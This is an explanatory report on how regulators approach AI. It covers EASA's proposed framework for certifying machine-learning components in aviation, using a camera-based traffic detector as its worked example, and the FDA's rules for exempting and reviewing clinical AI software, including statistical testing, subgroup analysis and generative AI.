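The list has two checks for explainability. The first is whether the system explains its outputs in a form people can understand, using a recognised technique such as feature attribution. The second is whether visual tools highlight the parts of an input that mattered to the output, which suits images better than CVs. Scania's engineers used SHAP to examine which features contributed to a detection, and could compare the results with the logical rules. The provider of ranking software could pass the first check by attaching SHAP to an opaque model and showing recruiters a readable chart for each applicant. Nothing on the list tests whether the chart accurately reflects what the model computed.

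## How EASA proposes to approve machine learning in aviation

The EU AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that new aviation rules on AI must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, is drafting those rules. Its main difficulty is approving a component that nobody programmed line by line.

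One such component is a traffic detector for small aircraft. Cameras film the sky, a neural network picks out other aircraft in the images, and a display shows the pilot where they are. Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed such a system and studied with EASA what certifying it would involve. If the network misses a glider, the pilot may not see it in time either, so a good average score is not enough.

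EASA has not finished any general rules on AI. Its fullest published guidance is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024), which sets objectives for applicants, but meeting them does not guarantee approval. The guidance can still bind a particular company through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design with features that existing rules do not cover. EASA reported in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects in this way.

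| Document | Date | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published guidance, not binding | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | General specifications for the same kinds of system |
| Second NPA | Not published by September 2026 | Planned | Changes to the rules for each area of aviation |
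| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds advanced automation and further AI techniques |

The first NPA contains general standards that no existing aviation regulation refers to yet. The second will connect them to the rules that companies follow. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list seventeen regulations and sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, from aircraft design and pilot licensing to ground handling. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first NPA.

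### Why ordinary software certification does not fit

Aviation engineers call their usual method *development assurance*. They start with what the aircraft must do and break this down into requirements for each system, then for each piece of software, until a programmer can write code to meet each one. Reviewers check that every requirement has code and a test. They also check that every piece of code has a requirement, because code without one might do something that nobody intended.

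Suppose the traffic detector has to report any aircraft within three kilometres. Engineers can't write rules about pixels for this, because they can't specify every pattern of grey that a distant glider makes against a cloud. The developer instead collects images in which people have marked the aircraft, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the marks. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe this formally in the joint project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. A function f gives the right answer f(x) for every image x, but it is too complex to program. Training produces an approximation, f̂, from pairs of images and answers, some of which contain small errors in the answers.

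The code that runs the network can still pass the old checks. It consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a reviewer can trace each line to a requirement to do that arithmetic. But the parameters determine what the detector recognises, and no requirement corresponds to any individual parameter. Software testers also try to confirm that their tests run every branch of a program, but one image may run almost all of the network's code and reveal very little about how the detector will handle the next image.

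### The four parts of the framework

EASA's alternative has four parts. *Trustworthiness analysis* establishes what the system is for and what could go wrong. *AI assurance* covers evidence that the developer built and trained the system properly, explanations for technical staff, and data recording. *Human factors* covers the people who work with the system and the explanations they receive. *Safety risk mitigation* deals with the remaining risk.

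The applicant begins the trustworthiness analysis by describing how people will use the system. The applicant lists the users and their expected expertise, divides the tasks between them and the AI, and writes out scenarios, including some in which the AI performs badly. The applicant also defines the *operational domain*, the conditions in which the whole system should work. For the traffic detector, this might be daylight flight in clear weather below a certain altitude.

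Assessments of safety, security and ethics follow. The first two are already compulsory in aviation and need only additions for AI. The ethics assessment is newer, and EASA bases it on the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines. According to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, its topics include privacy, unfair bias and the risk that staff will lose skills they no longer practise. For example, a pilot who relies on a traffic display for years may get worse at spotting other aircraft through the window, which matters if the display fails.

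### AI levels and safety impact

EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have. Issue 02 has three main levels. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also includes a Level 0 below them. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI | Sorts flight recordings |
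| 1A | Adds to what the user perceives | Decides and acts | Marks traffic on a display |
| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Decides and acts | Suggests a right turn |
| 2A | Performs tasks assigned in advance | Oversees and can override | Flies the turn at the pilot's direction |
| 2B | Shares a goal and trades tasks with the user | Oversees and can override | Steers while the pilot manages speed |
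| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors remotely and can step in | Steers a drone with an operator on the ground |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Takes no part | Steers a drone that nobody is monitoring |

Engineers grade safety impact separately from these levels, by the worst likely consequence of a failure, because a system's level doesn't show how dangerous it is. A Level 1A display could contribute to a collision, while a Level 2B system that adjusts cabin lighting could hardly hurt anyone. For aircraft, an item whose failure could be catastrophic gets development assurance level A, and the levels for hazardous, major and minor consequences are B, C and D. Air traffic management has its own scales.

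The AI level and the assurance level together determine how much evidence the applicant must provide. Every application needs the full trustworthiness analysis, but EASA adjusts the objectives in the other three parts to both levels. Moving the traffic detector from Level 1A to Level 2B would add objectives about how the pilot and the system communicate and hand over tasks. Moving it from assurance level D to C would require more rigorous evidence that the network works. The second change might well follow from the first, since a missed aircraft is more dangerous when the pilot has left the steering to the software.

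Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or below. For *unsupervised learning*, in which the data have no labels, the limit is level D. EASA's reason is that nobody has yet worked out acceptable ways to meet some of the harder objectives at the higher levels. A network whose failure could by itself destroy an aircraft therefore cannot be approved under this guidance, however good its test results.

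Applicants also have to freeze the model before approval. EASA told Halldale, for its article on the NPA, *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposed rules would not permit learning during operations in certified environments. A developer could retrain the network on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change. The AI Act, by contrast, lets a high-risk system keep learning after release.

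### Learning assurance

EASA proposes *learning assurance* in place of line-by-line tracing for the trained part of the system. It defines this as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements, perform well on new data (*generalisation*) and keep working despite disturbances (*robustness*).

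The work depends on the *operational design domain* (ODD), a more detailed version of the operational domain that applies to the AI component alone. "Daylight and clear weather" may be detailed enough for a pilot's manual but not for choosing training images. The ODD for a traffic detector would need ranges for the sun's height, haze, the other aircraft's size, distance and angle, and the background of sky or ground. It would also need to cover combinations of these conditions, because a small aircraft that is easy to detect at two kilometres in clear air may be undetectable at one kilometre in haze.

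Engineers usually draw development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. Daedalean and EASA turned the V into a W for machine learning, adding steps for data and training in the middle. For the traffic detector, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. The developer collects and labels images that cover the ODD, and divides them into sets for training, validation and testing.
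2. Before training, the team chooses its measures of performance, the types of network it will try and the method for selecting one.
3. It trains candidate networks, compares them on the validation set, and picks the best.
4. It runs the chosen network on the test set, which has played no part so far, and passes the failures it finds to the safety assessment.
5. Engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machines they trained it on.
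6. They check the converted network's speed, memory use and accuracy, because the conversion may have changed its outputs.
7. An independent check confirms that the data matched the requirements and that the team used them correctly throughout.

If a team tests twenty networks on the same test set and keeps the best one, that network may have scored highest by chance on those images. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that developers must carefully control any testing of several models on the same set, or they may lose the guarantee that the result will generalise.

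A standard statistical bound shows what such a guarantee might look like. Let R̂ be the error rate on n independent test images, and R the error rate over all images from the same conditions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. A network that fails on 2% of the test images would, with 99% confidence, fail on no more than about 3.5% of images in general. Reducing the margin to 0.15 points would take a million images. The images would also have to be independent, and consecutive frames of one video are not, because they are nearly identical. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of a large aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, which helps explain why EASA excludes the most critical functions for now.

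The bound also doesn't cover images from other conditions. A network tested over Swiss farmland has no guarantee over the sea, however large the test set. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of the proposed Issue 03, EASA now calls the two domains a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer cannot trace an output to a requirement, but can establish that it arose in conditions the developer had declared and tested.

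That seems a reasonable but weaker substitute. People have to decide which conditions matter, so a factor nobody thought of will be missing from the ODD, the training images and the tests. Applicants also have little official help with this, because EASA states the objectives without prescribing tools or methods for meeting them, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out.

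### Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

EASA calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system. It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, on how the system produces its results. For technical staff, this includes what the Financial Stability Institute would call interpretability.

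Which explanation is suitable depends on the audience, so EASA separates *development and post-operations explainability*, for technical staff, from *operational explainability*, for the people using the system. The technical group includes developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who all want a detailed view of the model and usually have hours or months to study it.

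Engineers need explanations to find faults. Suppose the traffic detector performs well in tests, but a feature attribution shows that its outputs depend heavily on the horizon. Perhaps most of the aircraft in the training images were near the horizon. The engineers would then know to look for failures when aircraft appear against high cloud, and to collect more images of that kind. Cima and colleagues surveyed methods for explaining whole systems and single outputs, partly to see whether these could fill gaps in learning assurance.

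Certifiers use explanations to judge whether test results are likely to hold in new conditions. An attribution that highlights the other aircraft's outline gives some reason to expect the detector to work over a new landscape, while one that highlights the horizon gives a reason to doubt it. Attributions are supporting evidence at best, because they may not reflect how the detector actually produced its output.

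EASA makes data recording part of AI assurance because no explanation method can recover facts that nobody stored. After a near miss, investigators would want to know what the camera recorded, what the network produced, whether any monitor raised a warning and what the display showed the pilot. The operator can also use the recordings to track the system's performance from day to day.

The concept paper's objectives for this side of explainability ask the applicant to:

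- identify everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise;
- specify what each of them needs to know;
- choose and document methods that supply it, for the model as a whole or for single outputs;
- give an indication of how much confidence the output deserves;
- monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD and outputs within their expected limits;
- record enough data to reconstruct the system's behaviour afterwards.

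An applicant could show compliance with the first three through documents and worked analyses that the certifier can question. The others concern functions of the aircraft's equipment, so the applicant would have to demonstrate them. For example, the applicant might feed the detector images of dense fog and check that the monitor reports them and the recorder stores the report.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

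A pilot needs much less information than an engineer, and needs it sooner. If two light aircraft fly towards each other, each at 60 metres per second, the distance between them shrinks by 120 metres every second. A detection at three kilometres therefore leaves 25 seconds to find the other aircraft, decide what to do and turn. Pilots should not have to spend that time studying a heat map of pixels. EASA expects operational explanations to help users anticipate what the AI will do, understand its decisions and actions, and come to trust it.

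The table lists the main objectives for these explanations. Its second and third columns show how an applicant might meet them for the traffic detector. EASA has drafted "anticipated means of compliance" for many of its objectives but does not treat them as final.

| Objective | Traffic detector | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Need: decide which outputs require an explanation | A collision warning does; a routine status light may not | Analysis of the pilot's tasks |
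| Form: make it clear and unambiguous | A box around the aircraft, with its direction and relative height | Trials in which pilots interpret the display |
| Relevance: let the user judge whether the output is appropriate | Enough information to find the aircraft through the windscreen | Simulator flights with true and false warnings |
| Level of detail: suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise | Position and confidence, with no account of the network's layers | Reaction times with more and less detail |
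| Timing: suit the urgency | Position at once; further analysis after landing | Measured delay between image and display |
| Further detail: supply it on request | A larger view of the image | Tests of workload while the pilot uses it |
| Validity: ensure that the explanation is correct for that output | The box marks what caused the detection | Tests that hide the boxed area and check that the detection disappears |

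Some of these objectives conflict. Extra detail may help a pilot reject a false warning, but it takes longer to read. A controller planning traffic twenty minutes ahead has more time, so a list of the factors behind a suggested route might be worth reading.

Validity is easier to check here than in lending or recruitment, because a pilot can look where the box points, while a refused loan applicant cannot test whether her debts really drove her score. But this check works only when the network detects something. If it misses a glider, there is no output to explain, and the display looks the same as it would in an empty sky.

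EASA treats explanation as one part of human factors, alongside task division, interface design and the handling of errors and failures. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether a person could realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions. For the traffic detector, that means asking whether a pilot busy with an engine problem would notice that the system had stopped working.

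### Monitoring in flight and mitigating the remaining risk

The rest of the system has to catch aircraft that the network misses. Cima and colleagues examined how a network would work with conventional tracking software, which combines detections from successive images. Suppose the network finds a nearby aircraft in 90% of images. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing the aircraft in five images in a row would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. In practice, misses tend to cluster, because the haze or glare that hid the aircraft in one image is still there in the next. Developers therefore need to know what kinds of error the network makes as well as how many.

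A *runtime monitor* checks the images during flight for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike the data the developer used to train and test the network. Some checks are simple, such as whether an image is too dark. Others compare the image statistically with the training data. If the monitor finds that conditions are now outside the ODD, the display can show that the detector is unavailable, and the pilot goes back to searching the sky unaided. This message may be the most useful explanation the system gives, although it does not describe how the network works.

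Monitors also make errors. One that is too strict would switch the detector off so often that pilots would ignore the detector, while one that is too lenient would accept images on which the network is unreliable. An unfamiliar type of drone might also change the image too little for the monitor to flag it.

In the fourth part, safety risk mitigation, EASA accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. The applicant has to consider whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, add protection that doesn't depend on understanding the network. This could be a conventional backup, a limit on what the AI can command, or a narrower set of permitted conditions.

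An obvious backup for the traffic detector is existing equipment that receives radio signals from other aircraft. This equipment can't detect aircraft that don't transmit, including many gliders, which are among the aircraft for which a camera is most useful. The backup for those is the pilot, as long as the pilot keeps looking out for them.

Mitigation can compensate for a missing explanation when something independent catches the error in time, but the applicant must still provide the other evidence. Designers can sometimes give one item a lower assurance level because another part of the design backs it up, but Issue 02 rules this out for items inside an AI component. EASA is more flexible about tools that approved organisations use on the ground. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool itself may not need approval, and the person checking does not need to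 know how the tool produced that output.

### Objections and the next stage

Pilots' organisations want a stricter approach. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants authorities to certify AI to the same standards as any other system, and humans to remain the sole decision-makers. A joint paper with the international pilots' federation sets out the association's position on human control, which *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (de Vos, 2026) describes as uncompromising.

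Taken literally, the demand for understandable processing would exclude most deep neural networks, including the traffic detector, even if the detector prevented collisions and even though a pilot can check its warnings by looking outside. The association has a stronger case when it warns that an AI system may reach the limits of its ODD and produce invented answers without alerting the user. EASA's monitoring objectives address this problem, but their effectiveness depends on the quality of the monitors. The demand for human decision-makers conflicts more directly with the NPA, which covers Level 2 systems that can select and carry out actions under supervision.

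The disagreement may have no practical effect for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. Early products are likely to be more modest. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun alerts as a possible first application, followed by traffic detection.

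Manufacturers that want to sell in the United States also need the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept their evidence. The FAA published its own AI roadmap in 2024, which separates models that are fixed before use from models that keep learning, and favours starting with low-risk uses. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA said their leaders would regularly review joint work on certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Without a common approach, a company might have to produce two different sets of evidence for the same network.

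The proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) noted in its announcement that the human user might be remote from the operation or not present at all. Far fewer people would then be there to use operational explanations. According to mefby, EASA proposes replacing the supervising pilot with either a remote person who intervenes when the system raises an alert or a separate system that oversees the first. The second option would need strong evidence of its own, since nobody would be there to notice if both systems failed together.

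According to mefby, Issue 03 would also allow the required assurance level to be reduced by one if the applicant demonstrates that the AI system makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case, and could not grant the reduction where a failure could be catastrophic. For the traffic detector, EASA could accept less evidence about the network because pilots miss even more aircraft without it. This is reasonable if the benefit is real, but the applicant would have to measure that benefit in actual flying, where near misses are rare and pilots may look outside less once they have the display.

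## How the FDA decides which medical software to review, and on what evidence

EASA treats explanations as part of the evidence for approving a system. In US medicine, an explanation can also help exempt a product from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. The law exempts some programs that advise doctors, partly because the doctor can review the basis for the advice. AI software that isn't exempt usually needs the FDA's permission before it goes on sale. The agency bases that decision mainly on tests of how well the product works.

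### The four criteria for exemption

Programs that help health professionals make decisions about patients are known as *clinical decision support*. Congress exempted some of them in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, gives the agency's reading of the four criteria. A software function must meet all of them:

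1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns and signals from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

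The rule about images and signals prevents much of medical AI from being exempt. Software that analyses X-rays, heart traces or genetic sequences is a device, however well its maker can explain it. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between medical information, such as a single glucose result from a laboratory, and a pattern, such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor. Software that advises patients or their carers is also a device. The test applies to each function separately, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions.

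The criterion on independent review relies on the doctor to check the software. If she can see why a program recommends a drug, she may notice that the reason does not fit her patient. A wrong recommendation would then do less harm, and the FDA would have less need to examine the program. This works only if doctors do catch such errors, and researchers have run several experiments to test whether they do.

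### What the developer should disclose

To meet the criterion on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers give the professional:

- the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language description of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies;
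- the relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything missing or unexpected in her data.

The FDA expects developers to provide adequate background information, even if the software is complex or proprietary, and to put the most useful information first without overloading the reader. A developer can choose another approach if it still allows independent review, but may need to test this with users.

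Most of this is documentation and global explanation. A developer can describe its general approach as "AI/ML techniques", which gives a doctor very little information about why the software recommended a biopsy for a particular patient. But the FDA's examples, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces in a transcript, suggest that the agency wants more. In one example, a developer trained a tool on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. The tool meets the other three criteria and its use is not urgent, but it still counts as a device because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

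That last gap concerns local explanation, so a developer with an opaque model would probably have to add an explanation of individual outputs to qualify. The FDA does not specify whether a feature attribution would be enough. In another example, a tool that ranks treatments for depression does not qualify because it neither supplies the full reports of the studies behind the ranking nor identifies the ones that best match the patient. A doctor could check those reports herself, which she cannot do with an attribution.

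### Two tools put to the test

Suppose one company makes a tool that matches a patient's records to published guidelines and suggests blood pressure drugs to the family doctor. Another makes a tool that warns hospital nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Criterion | Blood pressure tool | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of images, signals or patterns | Passes, because it uses diagnoses, laboratory results and readings from clinic visits | Passes with occasional measurements, but fails if it analyses hourly pulse readings |
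| Uses medical information | Passes | Depends on the measurements in the same way |
| Supports a professional's decision | Passes, because it lists several drugs to choose from | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
| Allows independent review | Passes, because it shows the guideline, the patient's matching details and any missing data | Fails, because the nurse has too little time to review the basis |
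| Result | Exempt | Medical device |

Better explanations would not exempt the sepsis alert. The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision allows independent review, because the professional is unlikely to have time for it. It also expects automation bias to increase in urgent situations. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA supports its concern with only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. That is thin support for a rule covering so much of hospital medicine, but the FDA's point about lack of time doesn't depend on the article.

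The FDA doesn't have to check whether the blood pressure tool recommends the right drugs. If the developer used an outdated guideline, it is up to a doctor to notice the guideline's date.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 without first seeking public comment, then reissued it on 29 January to delete a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The table compares the 2022 and 2026 versions, drawing on analyses by lawyers in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) and the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

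| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still makes it a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores for a specific disease | Make the software a device | The FDA has deleted this statement and lists several risk scores among the functions it does not intend to regulate |
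| Time-critical decisions | Count against supporting a professional's decision | Count mainly against independent review |
| Description of the method | Inputs, algorithm logic or methods, datasets and validation | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |

The change on single recommendations removes the incentive developers had under the 2022 guidance to add unsuitable alternatives to a list just to avoid regulation. But the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", as the law firm Covington points out, and a developer will often have a commercial reason to decide that its software's one answer is the only appropriate one. The FDA also still holds that such software is legally a device. As Gonzalez and Newberger note, this lets the agency withdraw its leniency later.

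Whether the FDA regulates a risk score now depends on details such as how far ahead it predicts and what data it uses. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a standard blood test. It does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts a problem within the next 24 hours, or if it uses genetic data of no established relevance. It does not intend to regulate software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. These examples give little guidance to a developer whose tool predicts events over the next two weeks.

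Covington observes that the guidance leaves open how AI products could meet the criteria, although the agency's commissioner presented it as a way to promote innovation in AI. For instance, the guidance doesn't discuss chatbots for doctors. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the lighter disclosure for complex algorithms but worry that risk scores could harm patients if nobody has validated them properly. That worry seems justified, because the exemption relies on doctors to catch mistakes and the revision lets developers give doctors less detail.

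### Premarket review of an AI device

Software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and outlines the suspicious area for a radiologist cannot be exempt, because it analyses images. The FDA's main advice on what to submit for such a product is its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

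The manufacturer first describes the software's intended use, including the patients, the users, the setting, the degree of automation and how the output fits into clinical work. The evidence has to match this description. If the software only moves urgent X-rays up a queue, the manufacturer may need to show how quickly and reliably it does so. If radiologists will use outlines drawn by the software to make diagnoses, the manufacturer has to show that the outlines improve the diagnoses, or at least do not make them worse.

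In the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer shows that its product is *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on the market. The older device need not use AI, but both must have the same intended use, and the AI must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, among other requirements. This comparison saves work for the manufacturer and the FDA, but equivalence to a mediocre device is little evidence that the new one is good. A new type of device with no suitable predecessor can go through the De Novo procedure, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

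#### Clinical performance

The manufacturer then has to test the software on patients whose data it did not use in development. The FDA wants the manufacturer to fix the test plan, including the criteria for success, beforehand. Developers should not see the test data, and the people who establish the correct diagnoses should not see the software's output. The FDA also asks whether the version tested is the one that will be sold. It suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, because results from one hospital might depend on that hospital's patients and machines.

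Suppose the test includes 200 patients with a collapsed lung and the software detects 180 of them. Its *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients it detects, is 180/200, or 90%. Another 200 patients would give a slightly different figure, so the FDA asks for a confidence interval with every estimate. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

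With p = 0.9, n = 200 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 85% to 93%. The software passes if the manufacturer promised a lower end above 80%, but fails if the promise was 87%, even though the software detected 90% of the cases.

Software that flagged every X-ray would have perfect sensitivity, so the test also needs patients without the disease. They are used to measure *specificity*, the share of them that the software correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose specificity is 95%. In a hospital where 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, 10,000 X-rays would include 100 real cases, and the software would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 15% of its warnings would be correct, and radiologists need to know this when deciding how to respond to a warning.

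For imaging software that helps doctors make decisions, the main evidence is usually a *reader study*, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software. A good model may not help if radiologists ignore it, and may do harm if they trust it too much. The FDA draws on a principle that manufacturers should evaluate the "Human-AI team" as well as the model. Reader studies are probably the closest the review comes to testing whether human oversight works.

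#### Subgroups

Software can perform well overall but poorly for some patients. The FDA therefore recommends reporting results separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment. These results are often imprecise because the subgroups are small. If 20 of the 200 patients with a collapsed lung were over 80 and the software detected 18 of them, the sensitivity for that group is again 90%, but the confidence interval now runs from about 70% to 97%. The FDA expects a subgroup to be large enough for a firm conclusion only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Reviewers may therefore clear a device without knowing whether it works as well for the oldest patients as for others.

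The choice of subgroups also matters. Doctors treat many collapsed lungs with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) found that a model performed much better on collapsed lungs with a drain than on those without one. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis. A manufacturer that compared performance only by sex and age could miss this difference.

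#### Labelling and later changes

Users can read in the labelling what the FDA's reviewers have learned. For the X-ray software, the labelling would list the X-ray machines that work with it, describe the data used to develop and test it, and give its performance with confidence intervals, its results for important subgroups and its known limitations. Users may benefit from knowing, for example, that the training data contained few patients with a rare form of the disease. The FDA cautions that telling users about a serious risk may not be enough to control it, so a manufacturer can't always make up for poor performance in one group with a warning.

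A manufacturer that wants to retrain its software after release can specify the changes in advance in a *predetermined change control plan* and ask the FDA to authorise them along with the device. For example, it might plan to add training images from a new X-ray machine and release the new version only if its sensitivity stays above a set level. If the FDA agrees, changes within the plan need no further submission. This is somewhat more flexible than EASA's approach, though both regulators want to know in advance what will change.

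Performance can also decline when the software stays the same, because hospitals buy new equipment or see different patients. The FDA encourages manufacturers to plan how they will monitor for this, but generally does not require a plan in a 510(k) submission. For the riskiest devices, it can make monitoring a condition of approval.

### Where explanation enters the review

FDA reviewers mostly want to know how often the software is right, for which patients and with which users. They also want a technical description of the model, covering its architecture, inputs, training methods and thresholds, that would allow a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. The FDA does not require the manufacturer to show why the software flagged each X-ray. The technical description is a detailed global explanation of how the developer made the model, but a practitioner could follow every step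 and still not know what feature of an X-ray the finished network responds to.

The description helps reviewers decide what to test. The FDA notes that a model may learn patterns specific to its training data that have nothing to do with the disease. If a reviewer learns that most of the diseased patients came from one hospital, she can ask for results from other hospitals. A heat map that highlights chest drains would give her a reason to ask for results from patients without drains.

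The FDA regards explanations shown to users as features that need testing. It accepts that visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence, but warns that badly designed or unvalidated ones could "significantly mislead users", so it asks manufacturers to develop and validate them through appropriate testing. This is a better rule than only requiring an explanation, because increased confidence is harmful when the output is wrong.

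The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is exploring explainability through its AI Airlock, a programme launched in 2024 in which it works with companies on evidence for AI products that existing rules do not fit well. The pilot covered explainability, invented outputs and monitoring after release. The Airlock lets the regulator study what clinicians can use before it writes requirements, whereas an American manufacturer has to make its own case in each submission. From 2028, a notified body in the EU may have to examine the same software under both medical device law and the AI Act.

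### Testing generative AI

Tests on a representative sample work best when a device has a limited range of inputs and outputs. A chatbot that discusses symptoms can receive almost any question and produce almost any answer. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked for comments on how to deal with this. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy change, according to the FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

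The agency is considering an approach that borrows from how doctors qualify. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the paper's proposal to evaluate the final product as users will encounter it, rather than the underlying model alone. The manufacturer would first run the product through standard tests of clinical knowledge, analysis and safe behaviour, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists ways to do this, including running the product on real cases without letting it affect care, and having clinicians judge its answers.

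The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the product acts and how badly an error could hurt someone. The FDA might also accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that the paper does not explain how manufacturers should set pass marks for outputs that vary, which seems a more basic problem than the choice of tests.

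The FDA's proposed response to an opaque model is thus more testing and monitoring. Medical licensing offers a precedent, since examiners cannot inspect a doctor's brain either. But a doctor who passes an exam usually has other abilities that the exam did not test, and it is less clear that this holds for a language model. Hundreds of people and organisations commented on the paper, as reported by Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

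### Whether validation matters more than explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that doctors should not rely on today's explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. A heat map may show which part of a lung a model responded to, but not what it responded to there. The doctor will tend to assume that it was whatever she would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including tests at other hospitals. Doctors already prescribe drugs such as paracetamol, whose mechanism researchers only partly understand, because trials have shown that they work.

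Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) add in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post-hoc explanations may be plausible without reflecting how the system actually reached its output. They call what users gain from such explanations "ersatz understanding". They argue that regulators should focus on safety and effectiveness, particularly how a system performs when its intended users work with it.

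Validation data can share a model's mistake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The models learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, but only because hospitals gave them intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to send low-risk patients home would have endangered patients with asthma. Testing on more records from similar hospitals would have made the prediction look correct. Researchers on the original project in the 1990s noticed the error because one of their models consisted of rules they could read, including one that linked asthma to lower risk.

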